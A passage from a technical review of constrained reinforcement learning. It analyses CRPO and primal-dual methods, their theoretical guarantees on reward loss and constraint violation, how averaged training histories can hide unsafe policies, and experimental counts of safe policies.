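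The multiplier is usually unknown, but *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to bound it. If some policy stays below the limit by a margin ξ, then λ* is at most the difference in reward between π* and this policy, divided by ξ. When rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, this bound is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ), the form that appears in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024). For several constraints, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives a similar bound on the sum Λ if one policy stays below every limit by that margin.

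Adding b to the gap makes it non-negative for every admitted policy and raises its mean to at most η + b. Markov's inequality then gives

P(gap ≥ x) ≤ (η + b)/(x + b).

Xu and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from their proof and strong duality. The probability is over the random draw of the policy, in a run where the estimates are accurate. Adding δ to the right side also accounts for runs where they are inaccurate.

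Suppose, as before, that π* earns 8 out of a possible 10, and that a known safe policy earns 4 with a cost that is 2 below the limit. Then λ* is at most 4/2 = 2, and b is 2 × 0.505 = 1.01. The table gives the resulting upper bounds.

| Reward lost compared with π* | Chance if no admitted policy beats π* | Chance if admitted policies can beat π* by up to 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 50% | 75% |
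| 2 or more | 25% | 50% |
| 4 or more | 12.5% | 30% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 17% |

No better bound follows from the averages alone. If 30% of the admitted policies lose 4 and the other 70% gain 1.01, the mean loss is about 0.5, which the theorem allows, although CRPO may never produce such a set in practice.

To reduce the chance of losing half the optimal reward to 5%, the designer would need a tolerance of about 0.069. With C = 1, this takes about 21 million updates instead of 400,000. The bound on cost needs no such correction, because it already applies to every policy that could be drawn.

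### The theorem for neural networks

Theorem 2 replaces the tables with networks that have one hidden layer of m units, and trains only the weights into that layer. Apart from constants, it bounds both the average reward loss and the average violation by

1/((1 − γ)√T) + L/((1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)),

where L grows very slowly with T, m and 1/δ. The second term reflects what a network of finite width cannot represent or learn. More training does not reduce it, and the tolerance must be at least as large.

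Because the exponent is only 1/8, halving the width term requires a network 256 times as wide. The explicit version of the theorem in the appendix includes a factor of m in the first term that the main statement omits. With that factor, halving both terms requires about 262,000 times as many updates.

With L and the constants set to 1, the width term at γ = 0.9 is about 316/m^(1/8). For 128 units this is 172, while the largest possible reward is 10. Reducing the term to 0.5 would take about 2.6 × 10²² units. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as networks grow, but its bound is too large to be useful for a network of ordinary size.

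The guarantee also rests on four assumptions. The features of visited state-action pairs must not concentrate near any hyperplane through the origin, and the true action values must belong to a class of functions that infinitely wide networks can represent. The other two require light-tailed noise, one in TD learning and the other in the samples used to estimate the costs. Xu and colleagues note that the proof works without these two, but the bound then grows polynomially rather than logarithmically in 1/δ.

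The appendix also assumes, "without loss of generality", that every policy met in training visits often enough the states and actions that π* visits. This is a substantial restriction. A robot that spends its early training in one corner of a room would not satisfy it if the best route lies elsewhere. The tabular theorem's TD result relies on a milder assumption of the same kind, that no policy stops visiting part of the table.

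Strong duality does not hold in general when the policy must come from a particular family of networks, as *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* notes. The limit b on the extra reward still applies, because Theorem 2 compares the returned policy with the best of all policies, and the Lagrangian inequality holds for every policy, including those a network can represent.

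Xu and colleagues presented CRPO's 1/√T rate for violations as an advantage over a primal-dual method whose violation bound shrank only as T^(−1/4). Ding and colleagues have since proved a 1/√T rate for both reward and violation in a primal-dual method with function approximation, apart from an approximation error. The rates are now equal, but the primal-dual bound applies to an average over the whole training history, while CRPO's covers only policies that passed the admission test.

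### The conditions in theory and in practice

Few practical runs meet the theorems' conditions. The bound on each policy's violation is still more robust than the bound on average reward, because it depends only on the admission test and the accuracy of the cost estimates.

| Condition in the theorems | Common practice | Violation of each admitted policy | Average reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance calculated from T and the problem's size | Tolerance fixed by hand | Bound holds at the chosen tolerance | Bound holds only if T is large enough |
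| Natural policy gradient with a constant step size | TRPO or PPO | Bound holds | No bound for a uniform draw |
| Accurate estimates at every update | A small batch of episodes per update | Bound fails for policies with underestimated costs | No bound |
| A table or an extremely wide network | A network with about a hundred units per layer | Bound holds if the cost estimates are accurate | No useful bound |

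With a fixed tolerance η, longer training can still lower the bound on reward loss, but the permitted violation stays at η. If the tolerance is too small for the number of updates, the proof no longer guarantees that there is any policy to draw. In experiments on Acrobot, Xu and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.5 to 10 and found almost identical learning curves. They conclude that CRPO is robust to the choice of tolerance. But those curves almost certainly describe the current policy, not the randomly drawn one, and a tolerance of 10 permits the drawn policy a violation 20 times as large as a tolerance of 0.5 does.

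Xu and colleagues also argue that the theorems imply similar results for TRPO, since it amounts to a natural policy gradient with an adaptive step size. The summed inequality would then weight each policy's reward gap by the size of its step. This would support drawing a policy with those same weights, as in Ghadimi and Lan's method, but not uniformly, as CRPO does. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a different update that clips changes in the action probabilities, and the paper proves no corresponding inequality for it.

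Small batches are the most serious departure, because they affect the safety bound. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) analyses the simplest estimate, the average cost of N independent episodes, and bounds the chance of an error larger than ε by exp(−Nε²/(2σ²)), where σ is the largest possible total cost. If σ is 10 and ε is 0.5, it takes about 3,700 episodes to bring this chance down to 1% for one policy. Keeping the chance of any such error at 1% over 400,000 updates takes about 14,000 episodes per update. With 20 episodes, the standard error could be as large as 2.2, more than four times ε. These are worst-case figures, but even if the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of only 2, the standard error with 20 episodes is 0.45, nearly as large as ε.

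A weaker guarantee holds when most estimates are accurate. Suppose 5% of a run's cost estimates are too low by more than e, and CRPO admits 36% of the run's policies. The policies with these bad estimates then make up at most 5/36, or about 14%, of the admitted set. The other admitted policies violate the limits by at most η + e. The share of bad estimates can be much higher in the admitted set than in the whole run because the test tends to admit policies whose costs are underestimated.

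Neither bound applies if the untested last policy is deployed instead of a drawn one. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes more generally that a guarantee for a uniform mixture of policies does not directly cover the final one.

### When a violation of η is tolerable

Violations of up to η can be common. CRPO keeps taking reward steps until the estimated cost passes d_i + η, so its effective limit is d_i + η rather than d_i. Where higher reward requires higher cost, many of the later admitted policies are likely to have costs between these two limits. A designer who needs the original limit has to allow for this in advance, for example by training with a tighter one.

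The excess is easiest to accept when harm grows in proportion to cost. Vaswani and colleagues mention wireless sensor networks with a limit on average power consumption. If the limit is 25 units and the tolerance is 1, a drawn policy may use 4% more power than planned, which a slightly larger battery could cover. But the excess accumulates, so a policy that exceeds its limit by 1 in expectation uses about 10,000 extra units over 10,000 episodes.

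A tolerance that looks small can be too loose when the cost counts rare and serious events. Suppose the cost is 1 if a vehicle crashes during an episode and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.01. With η = 0.5, a policy that crashes in half of its episodes would pass the test. A tolerance of 0.001 would be more reasonable, but in the tabular example with C = 1 it requires 100 billion updates. Estimating a crash rate near 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0005, half that tolerance, also takes about 40,000 episodes per policy.

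Vaswani and colleagues distinguish relaxed feasibility, where the returned policy may violate the limit by up to ε, from strict feasibility, where it may not violate the limit at all. They prove that strict feasibility needs about |S||A|/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples, where ζ is the largest margin that any policy can keep below the limit. The requirement is therefore largest when even the safest policy is close to the limit. In the example with ε = 0.5, a margin of 1 raises it from 400,000 samples to 40 million, and a margin of 0.5 raises it to 160 million. A matching lower bound shows that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can succeed with fewer samples on the hardest problems. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* finds the same pattern for agents that learn by running episodes.

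## What is guaranteed when the whole training history is averaged

The standard guarantee for primal-dual methods covers the uniform mixture of all iterates, including any that badly violate the constraints. After enough updates, the mixture achieves nearly optimal reward and nearly satisfies every constraint. This can be true even when half or all of the iterates violate a constraint.

### The two updates

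In its common form, which Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the vanilla scheme, update k has two parts:

1. Policy: multiply the probability of each action a in each state s by exp(α Q(s, a)), where Q = Q_0 − Σ_i λ_i Q_i, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Multipliers: add α(J_i(π_k) − d_i) to each λ_i, then set λ_i to 0 if it has become negative, or to a fixed cap U if it has risen above U.

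A multiplier therefore rises after a policy that exceeds the limit and falls after one that stays below it.

Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, use a stronger policy update, in which π_k is an optimal policy for the combined reward at the current multipliers. For m constraints and a permitted error ε, their theorem sets the number of updates to

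K = (4U²m² / (ε²(1 − γ)²)) · (1 + 1/(U − λ_max)²),

where λ_max is the largest optimal multiplier and U must be greater than λ_max. The mixture's expected reward is then within ε of the optimum, and its expected costs exceed the limits by at most ε. Both are averages over the iterates, so these expectations include the random draw. The theorem applies to a model of the environment estimated from samples. Errors in that model add a separate failure probability, which is over the sampling and not over the draw.

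### Why the average converges while the policies circle

The method amounts to a game in which one player chooses policies to raise the Lagrangian and the other chooses multipliers to lower it. With one constraint, the argument is short. Let v_k = J_1(π_k) − d_1 be the signed violation of iterate k. At λ_k, the policy π_k has the highest Lagrangian of all policies, including π*, whose violation is zero or negative. Therefore

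J_0(π*) − J_0(π_k) ≤ −λ_k v_k.

The multiplier takes gradient steps, starting from 0. A standard result for such steps compares it with any fixed λ between 0 and U:

Σ_k (λ − λ_k) v_k ≤ λ²/(2α) + αKV²/2,

where V is the largest possible size of v_k. The left side is the regret, the extra penalty that the fixed λ would have imposed over the whole run. With α = U/(V√K) it is at most UV√K, so the regret per update shrinks towards zero. A learner with this property is called a no-regret learner.

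Adding the two inequalities over all K updates gives

Σ_k (J_0(π*) − J_0(π_k)) + λ Σ_k v_k ≤ λ²/(2α) + αKV²/2.

Setting λ = 0 shows that the mean reward loss is at most UV/(2√K). Setting λ = U bounds the mean violation, provided the reward loss cannot be too negative. Strong duality ensures this, because the mixture's reward can exceed that of π* by at most λ* times the mixture's mean violation. The mean violation is therefore at most UV/((U − λ*)√K). *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses the same duality argument for long-run average rewards.

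Suppose again that γ = 0.9, total costs range from 0 to 10 and λ* = 2, and set U = 4. Both bounds are then 20/√K, which falls to 0.5 after 1,600 updates if each update solves its reinforcement learning problem exactly. Buckley and colleagues' formula, which also allows for rounding the multipliers, gives 128,000 updates for two constraints.

Solving each problem exactly takes a lot of computation and is not necessary. In *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Dong and Wang (2021) prove a rate of log(K)/√K with only one policy improvement per multiplier update. The policy player then has some regret too, but it also grows more slowly than K.

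These inequalities bound sums and do not force any single iterate to improve. In the two-action bandit, rearranging the Lagrangian gives

L = 0.3 − (λ − 1)(p − 0.3),

with the solution at λ = 1 and p = 0.3. From any other point, the combined gradient step of the two players is perpendicular to the line towards the solution. It leads around the solution and ends slightly farther away.

Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate this with the function xy, which one player minimises over x and the other maximises over y. If the players start at distance 1 from the solution and take 100 steps of size 0.1, they end at distance 1.64, but the average of the points they visit is 0.26 away. After 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the final distance is about 1.65, while the average is less than 0.03 away. In a CMDP, the probabilities and capped multipliers are bounded, so the iterates keep circling instead of spiralling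 outwards for ever.

The multiplier update explains the small average violation more directly. If the multiplier never reaches its cap, its final value is at least α times the sum of all signed violations, so that sum stays bounded as long as the multiplier does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a memory of the accumulated constraint deficit. But it reflects only the signed total, so a policy that satisfies the constraint with slack offsets an earlier violation.

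### Weak and strong violation

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over K iterates:

weak violation = max_i Σ_k (J_i(π_k) − d_i),

strong violation = max_i Σ_k max(0, J_i(π_k) − d_i).

In the weak sum, policies that satisfy a constraint with room to spare can offset policies that violate it. The strong sum adds up only the violations, so a bound on it also bounds the weak sum, but not the other way round. The same distinction applies to reward.

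The difference is easy to calculate in a two-state problem that Moskovitz and colleagues use. Action a_1 leads to state s_1 and brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Action a_2 leads to state s_2 and brings neither. Reward and cost are therefore always equal, much as running faster puts more strain on a robot's joints. Multiplying the totals by 1 − γ puts them between 0 and 1. The limit on cost is 1/2, so no policy within the limit can earn a reward of more than 1/2.

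Suppose K is even and the iterates alternate between always taking a_1 (value 1) and always taking a_2 (value 0). The mean reward and the mean cost are both 1/2, so the mixture is exactly optimal. The weak violation is 0, but the strong violation is K/4, because K/2 iterates exceed the limit by 1/2 each. A single draw has a 1/2 chance of returning a policy that exceeds the limit by 1/2, and otherwise it returns a policy that earns no reward.

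A primal-dual method with exact policy updates generates almost this history. The best policy always takes a_1 when the multiplier λ is below 1 and always a_2 when λ is above 1. With α = 0.12, each update moves λ by 0.06, so λ rises from 0 to 1.02 and then alternates between 0.96 and 1.02. Of the first 1,000 iterates, 508 always take a_1. The mean cost is 0.508, only 0.008 over the limit, but the strong violation is 254.

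Longer training brings the mean cost closer to 1/2, but about half of the iterates still violate the limit. If training used a tighter limit of 0.45, the mean cost would satisfy the original constraint, but about 45% of the iterates would still have a cost of 1.

Efroni and colleagues proved bounds on both weak and strong violation that hold with high probability over the data collected in training. For their two methods based on linear programming, the strong violation grows only as √K, apart from logarithmic factors. These methods solve an estimated constrained problem before each episode, so each policy can randomise as much as the constraint requires. For their dual and primal-dual methods, they proved this rate only for the weak violation. They believe the difference comes from the methods, not their analysis.

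Linear programming gives the better guarantee but needs much more computation. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps per episode, one of the two linear programs has about 5 million variables and the other about 50,000. The primal-dual method only has to evaluate and adjust the current policy.

A claim of zero violation can also refer to the weak sum. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno et al., 2024) compares the published bounds of ten algorithms. Of the six primal-dual methods, four have only weak bounds. One of these four, Triple-Q, has a violation bound of zero, and the alternating history above would also satisfy that bound.

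### Three ways to use the same history

A designer can draw one policy and keep it, draw a new one for each episode, or compute a single policy from the averaged occupancy measure. In the two-state problem, this single policy takes only a few lines to compute. Suppose every episode starts in s_1 and γ = 0.9. The table lists the discounted share of time each policy spends in each state-action pair.

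| State and action | Always a_1 | Always a_2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_1, a_1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s_1, a_2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| s_2, a_1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s_2, a_2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Dividing each action's share by the total for its state gives the new policy. In s_1 it takes a_1 with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, and in s_2 it always takes a_2. It therefore takes the costly action ten times on average and then never again. Its expected cost and reward are both exactly 1/2, the same as the mixture's, because these totals are linear in the occupancy measure. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) uses this construction to turn a mixture into one policy.

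| Use of the history | Expected cost, including any draw | Long-run mean cost of one device | Standard deviation between its episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent draw | 0.5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 |
| A new draw for each episode | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One policy from the averaged occupancy measure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

Only the averaged occupancy measure yields a single policy that meets the limit in expectation. But the result depends on where episodes start. If an episode starts in s_2 instead, this policy always takes a_2 and gets no reward, whereas the mixture still has an expected reward of 1/2.

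The costs of individual episodes can differ even when the expected totals match. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability at every step also has an expected cost of 1/2 here, but the standard deviation of its cost is only about 0.11. A designer who wants to avoid high-cost episodes would prefer this policy, although all of these options are equally good under the CMDP.

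Averaging the action probabilities in each state gives this even-chance policy. Its expected cost equals the average cost of the two original policies only because the cost of an action here does not depend on the state. Suppose instead that an episode has two steps and has cost 1 only if the agent takes a_1 both times. The two original policies then have an average cost of 1/2, but the policy with averaged probabilities has an expected cost of 1/4.

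Averaging network weights is even less reliable. Suppose a network has a single weight w and takes a_1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Two iterates with weights 10 and −4 take a_1 with probabilities of almost 1 and about 0.02, which average to 0.51. Their average weight is 3, which gives a probability of 0.95 and a cost nearly twice the permitted limit. In larger networks, two sets of weights can also represent the same policy with the hidden units in a different order, and averaging them can produce a different policy. When Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the table with a network in the two-state problem, averaging the parameters no longer converged.

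For large problems, the averaged policy is often proved to exist but not constructed. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the linearity of the totals to show that some policy has the average reward and cost of all the iterates, but this does not give the policy's network weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that finding a compact description of the average policy is difficult.

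Formal definitions can also obscure whether a policy is drawn once and kept or redrawn for each episode. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) describes policy mixing as drawing a new policy at the start of each episode. Chen and colleagues define a mixing policy as drawing one policy at the start and following it at every later step, which makes the draw permanent if the process never restarts. Their expected cost averages over the draw.

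The difference between the average over policies and a single run matters most for limits on long-run averages. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that, in its sensing problem, choosing a policy at random at the first step and then keeping it can achieve the constrained optimum. The limits are met on average over the possible choices, but each run has the long-run average of the policy it drew, which may exceed a limit however long the run continues.

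### What the two kinds of bound imply for one draw

Each iterate that violates a constraint by at least ε adds at least ε to the sum of positive violations for that constraint. With one constraint, at most (strong violation)/ε iterates can do so, and a uniform draw from the K iterates returns one of them with probability at most (strong violation)/(Kε). In the alternating history with ε = 1/2, the bound is (K/4)/(1/2) = K/2 iterates, which is exactly the number that exceed the limit by 1/2.

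Müller and colleagues use this argument to show that if the strong violation grows as K^a with a < 1, the share of iterates that violate a constraint by ε or more is at most of order K^(a−1)/ε, which goes to zero as training continues. They proved a bound with a = 0.93 for a regularised primal-dual method, the first such result for an efficient method of this kind. At that rate, halving the bound on this share takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

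With a = 1/2, it takes only four times as many. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already reached that rate with a dual method that needs more computation and a known safe policy to start. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) later reached it with a primal-dual method.

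Even a slowly growing strong violation does not guarantee that the last policy is safe. Suppose only the iterates whose numbers are perfect squares violated the limit, each by 1/2. The strong violation over K iterates would be about √K/2. A random draw from 10,000 iterates would be safe 99% of the time, but the last iterate would be unsafe because 10,000 is a perfect square.

A weak bound guarantees much less about a drawn policy. Total costs cannot be negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that a drawn policy has a cost of at least c is at most the mean cost divided by c. If the limit is 25 and the mean cost meets it exactly, up to half of the iterates could have a cost of 50, or up to 96% could have a cost of 26. By contrast, CRPO's admission test with a tolerance of 1 rules out every policy with a cost above 26, apart from estimation error.

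### A history in which every policy fails

The monitoring problem that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues study has three states, R_0, R_1 and R_2. From R_0 the agent moves to R_1 or R_2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R_0. The constraints require it to spend at least a third of its time in R_1 and at least a third in R_2. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in R_0. The optimal policy picks each of the two actions in a state with probability 1/2 and spends a third of its time in each state.

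Weighting R_1 and R_2 by λ_1 and λ_2 turns this into a problem with a single reward. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in R_0, which leaves too little time for R_1 and R_2. If λ_1 is above 1 and larger than λ_2, the best policy stays in R_1 forever. If λ_2 is above 1 and larger than λ_1, it stays in R_2 forever. At λ_1 = λ_2 = 1, every policy earns the same combined reward, as in the two-action bandit at λ = 1.

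Suppose that a training history consists of three kinds of policy.

| Policy | Share of history | Time in R_0 | Time in R_1 | Time in R_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to R_0 after every visit, choosing R_1 and R_2 equally often | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Stay in R_1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in R_2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The average is exactly optimal and the weak violation is zero, but every policy in the history violates at least one constraint. A random draw therefore always returns an unsafe policy, and drawing and testing several policies would not find a safe one.

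Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that the standard dual and primal-dual updates do not, in general, converge to optimal policies. The iterates do approach the optimal policy if it is the only one that maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. But some deterministic policy always maximises this Lagrangian, so an optimal policy that has to randomise is never the only maximiser. Methods that modify the standard updates can converge.

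They instead keep updating the multipliers after deployment. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of state and multipliers. After deployment, the multipliers rise and fall with the time the agent has spent in each region, and the agent changes its behaviour accordingly. Under their assumptions, the long-run averages within a single run meet the constraints with probability 1, and the expected reward falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to the multipliers' step size.

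They tested this on a continuous version of the task with four regions, which the agent had to monitor for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. In effect, the agent alternates between policies according to what it has already done, so each device meets the required averages. This requires updating the multipliers while the policy runs.

### When an averaged guarantee is enough

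Cancellation is harmless for some limits. In a multi-product inventory problem that Chen and colleagues study, a budget constrains total spending, and money that one policy saves is available to another. The same is true of energy from a shared supply or data over a metered connection. A constraint on expected total cost describes these limits well, and requiring every policy to meet the limit could rule out a useful combination of policies that stay under the limit and policies that exceed it.

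The designer still has to choose how to run the mixture. Suppose the two-state problem represents a transmitter that uses one unit of energy per episode under one policy and none under the other. Over 10,000 episodes, drawing a new policy for each episode uses about 5,000 units, with a standard deviation of 50. Drawing one policy and keeping it throughout uses either nothing or 10,000 units. Cycling through the stored policies in order uses exactly 5,000 units and needs no randomness.

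Permanent draws can also be acceptable in a large fleet if the limit applies to the whole fleet. If 1,000 transmitters each keep their own draw and share one energy supply, they together use about 500 units per episode, with a standard deviation of 16 across possible sets of draws. If they have separate batteries, transmitters cannot use the energy that others save.

Meeting a constraint on average does not ensure that it holds at each moment. Chen and colleagues also study a queueing system in which each pool has a fixed number of servers. Leaving servers idle tomorrow does not make up for using too many today, so a limit on expected use is only a relaxation of the real constraint. They modify the policy obtained from the relaxed problem before applying it to the original one.

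Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that averages and mixtures conceal oscillating costs and are therefore a poor guarantee for safety-critical systems. Müller and colleagues (2024) give the example of a vehicle that hits a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next, which does not undo the crash.

The example is decisive if every trip must meet the safety limit, but less so if the limit applies to the expected number of crashes. If half of a mixture's policies crash on 2% of trips and the rest never crash, the mixture causes as many crashes on average as a single policy that crashes on 1% of trips. However, the mixture spreads the risk unevenly, because passengers on half of the trips face twice the permitted rate.

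## Measured constraint violations among the policies seen in training

An averaged guarantee can hold even if half of the policies in a training history violate a limit. How many violate it in practice depends heavily on the algorithm and its settings. On one navigation task, the share of policies that met the constraint ranged from 2% to more than 99%. Most published measurements concern primal-dual methods, and there is much less evidence on CRPO and similar methods, which switch between steps that increase reward and steps that reduce cost.

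### Counting the safe policies

Mestres and colleagues provide the most direct count. They trained a simulated robot to reach a target in a square area with five obstacles. In one version the robot could move in any direction, and in the other it had to steer like a two-wheeled vehicle. They ran a primal-dual method with its multiplier starting at 0 and at 4, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update using an approximation of the constraint, and their own method, RL-SGF, which chooses each update so that the next policy should also be safe. Training took 1,500 updates in the first version and 4,000 in the second, with five random seeds for each method.

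| Method | Safe policies, free movement | Safe policies, steering | Unsafe policies per run (free movement, steering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% | about 1,100 and 3,900 |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% | about 220 and 670 |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% | about 2 and 11 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% | about 1 and 7 |

The percentages cover the whole training run, so each is the chance that a policy drawn uniformly from the full history of a randomly chosen run has an estimated cost within the limit. Even with the better starting multiplier, a draw from the primal-dual history would return an unsafe policy about one time in six or seven.

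The very low shares in the first row are probably due more to a slow start than to oscillation. The multiplier started at 0, which puts no weight on safety, and the step size was only 0.001. Mestres and colleagues note that a primal-dual method inevitably violates the constraint during training if its multiplier starts below the optimal value. Changing only the starting value raised the share of safe policies on the steering task from 2% to 83%, so these figures apply to particular training set-ups, not to primal-dual methods in general.

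The timing of the violations also matters, but the percentages do not reflect it. If all 670 unsafe policies came early in training, a designer could discard the first part of the history and draw safely from the rest, but discarding early policies would not help if the unsafe ones were spread evenly.

The primal-dual runs, which had the unsafe histories, also had lower returns than RL-SGF. Over the last 100 updates with free movement, RL-SGF had an average return of −39.95, compared with −52.99 and −55.53 for the two primal-dual runs (higher is better). With steering, RL-SGF averaged −48.01 and both primal-dual runs averaged about −60.6.

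A policy that counts as safe here may still hit obstacles, because the constraint only limits an expected total. Mestres and colleagues show that when the discount factor is close to 1, a policy that meets the constraint avoids collisions with probability at least 1 − βT, where β is a parameter and T is the number of steps. With free movement, β was 0.01 and T was 50, so the guaranteed chance of avoiding the obstacles is only 50%. With steering, β was 0.05, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. The policies may have been much safer than these bounds, but the percentages do not show whether they were.

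### Oscillation late in training

In two recent experiments, policies were still oscillating late in training, after 1,000 updates in one and 15,000 in the other, so the last policy may violate the constraints.

Lu and colleagues used the two-action bandit, with its limit of 0.3 on expected cost, and their settings determine the size of the swings. The policy's step size is 2 ln 2 (about 1.39), and the multiplier's is 2/√1000 (about 0.063). Suppose both actions start out equally likely and the multiplier λ starts at 0.

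Within a few updates, the policy almost always takes the first action. λ then rises by about 0.044 per update and passes 1 after roughly 24 updates. By then the policy favours the first action so strongly that reversing this takes roughly another 24 updates, during which λ climbs to about 2. The policy then switches almost completely to the second action. λ now falls by only 0.019 per update, so more than 100 updates pass before the policy returns to the first action.

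A full cycle takes about 150 updates, so 1,000 updates contain six or seven cycles. About 30% of the policies have a cost close to 1, more than three times the limit, and nearly all the others earn almost no reward. Whether the last policy is safe depends on where in the cycle training stops. Halving both step sizes roughly doubles the length of each cycle but leaves the swings about the same size, because the policy and the multiplier follow nearly the same path at half the speed.

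*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* measures late oscillation on a larger scale. Its test problem has ten states, six actions and four steps per episode, and the constraint requires an expected total of at least 2.14. The experiment compares an ordinary primal-dual method with a regularised one, each trained for 15,000 updates with 30 seeds. One variant of the experiment collects 32,000 new episodes before every update, and the other adds a single new episode to all the earlier data. The researchers built the problem themselves, so they could calculate each policy's expected total exactly.

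For each run, the width is the range of constraint gaps among every tenth policy from the last 2,000 updates, after discarding the highest and lowest 10% of the gaps. The table gives the median width across seeds, with the middle half of the seeds in brackets.

| Data collection | Ordinary primal-dual | Regularised |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 new episodes per update | 0.2234 (0.2199 to 0.2247) | 0.0027 (0.0023 to 0.0037) |
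| One new episode per update | 0.1790 (0.0794 to 0.3122) | 0.0068 (0.0052 to 0.0084) |

With large batches, the constraint values of the ordinary method's policies varied by about 10% of the threshold, about 80 times as much as those of the regularised method's policies. The oscillation was just as strong with 32,000 new episodes per update and was nearly identical from seed to seed, so sampling noise cannot be the main cause and more data per update would not remove it.

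The width alone does not give the share of unsafe policies, because it does not show which side of the threshold the policies lie on. The ordinary method probably has policies on both sides, since its multiplier keeps pushing the average back towards the threshold. The regularised method may stay slightly on the wrong side. According to the paper's analysis, whenever the multiplier is positive, the regularised optimum misses the threshold by the regularisation strength times the multiplier. The strength was 0.02, so a multiplier of 1 would give a shortfall of 0.02, about three to seven times the measured width. In that case, almost every late policy from the regularised method would violate the constraint slightly, while about half of the ordinary method's policies might violate it by more.

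Discarding the top and bottom 10% removes 20 of the 200 policies at each end, including those with the worst violations. The width is therefore a robust measure of oscillation, but it does not measure how badly a randomly drawn policy could violate the constraints.

Müller and colleagues had already found in simple simulated environments that the strong violation, which does not let safe policies offset unsafe ones, grew sublinearly for their regularised method but not for the unregularised methods. They concluded that error cancellation is a practical problem, not just a theoretical one.

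### Extreme behaviour in earlier control experiments

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues showed such swings in simulated control tasks, running each experiment with eight seeds. In one task, the walker described earlier alternated between walking normally and lying down.

In another task, Catch, an agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Each step in the three leftmost columns counted 0.2 toward a limit of 1.0, which allowed about five such steps per episode. An agent could catch every ball within this limit by entering those columns only at the last moment. The primal-dual agent instead alternated between catching the ball but staying on the left too long, and meeting the constraint by ignoring balls that fell there.

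In the third task, Reacher, a simulated arm has to keep its tip in a target area, and Moskovitz and colleagues added a constraint on the arm's speed. A successful policy moved quickly while keeping the tip inside the area. The primal-dual agent either stopped moving inside the area or swung the arm in a circle at full speed, regardless of the target.

A random draw from such a history would often return one of the two extremes, although the average over the history may look acceptable. But these experiments do not show how common the problem is, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose tasks and limits that made standard agents oscillate. They also found the opposite bias in an earlier benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, where earlier researchers had set the constraint thresholds to extreme values to avoid oscillation. Near the lowest or highest possible limit, either the reward or the constraint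 dominates, and the best policy resembles the solution to an ordinary single-objective problem. Results from only one kind of benchmark could therefore make oscillation look universal or absent.

The score that Moskovitz and colleagues used also combines the two kinds of failure. It is the task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. A policy that lies on the ground and one that walks too tall can both score poorly, but only the second violates the constraint. The share of unsafe policies therefore can't be determined from these scores.

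### Evidence on switching methods

CRPO responds to a violation differently from a primal-dual method, so its histories need not show the same swings. Suppose CRPO runs on the same bandit with equal starting probabilities, exact estimates, a step size of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05. It takes cost steps until the cost falls below 0.35. From then on, it alternates between a policy with a cost of 0.332, which it admits, and one with a cost of 0.354, which it rejects.

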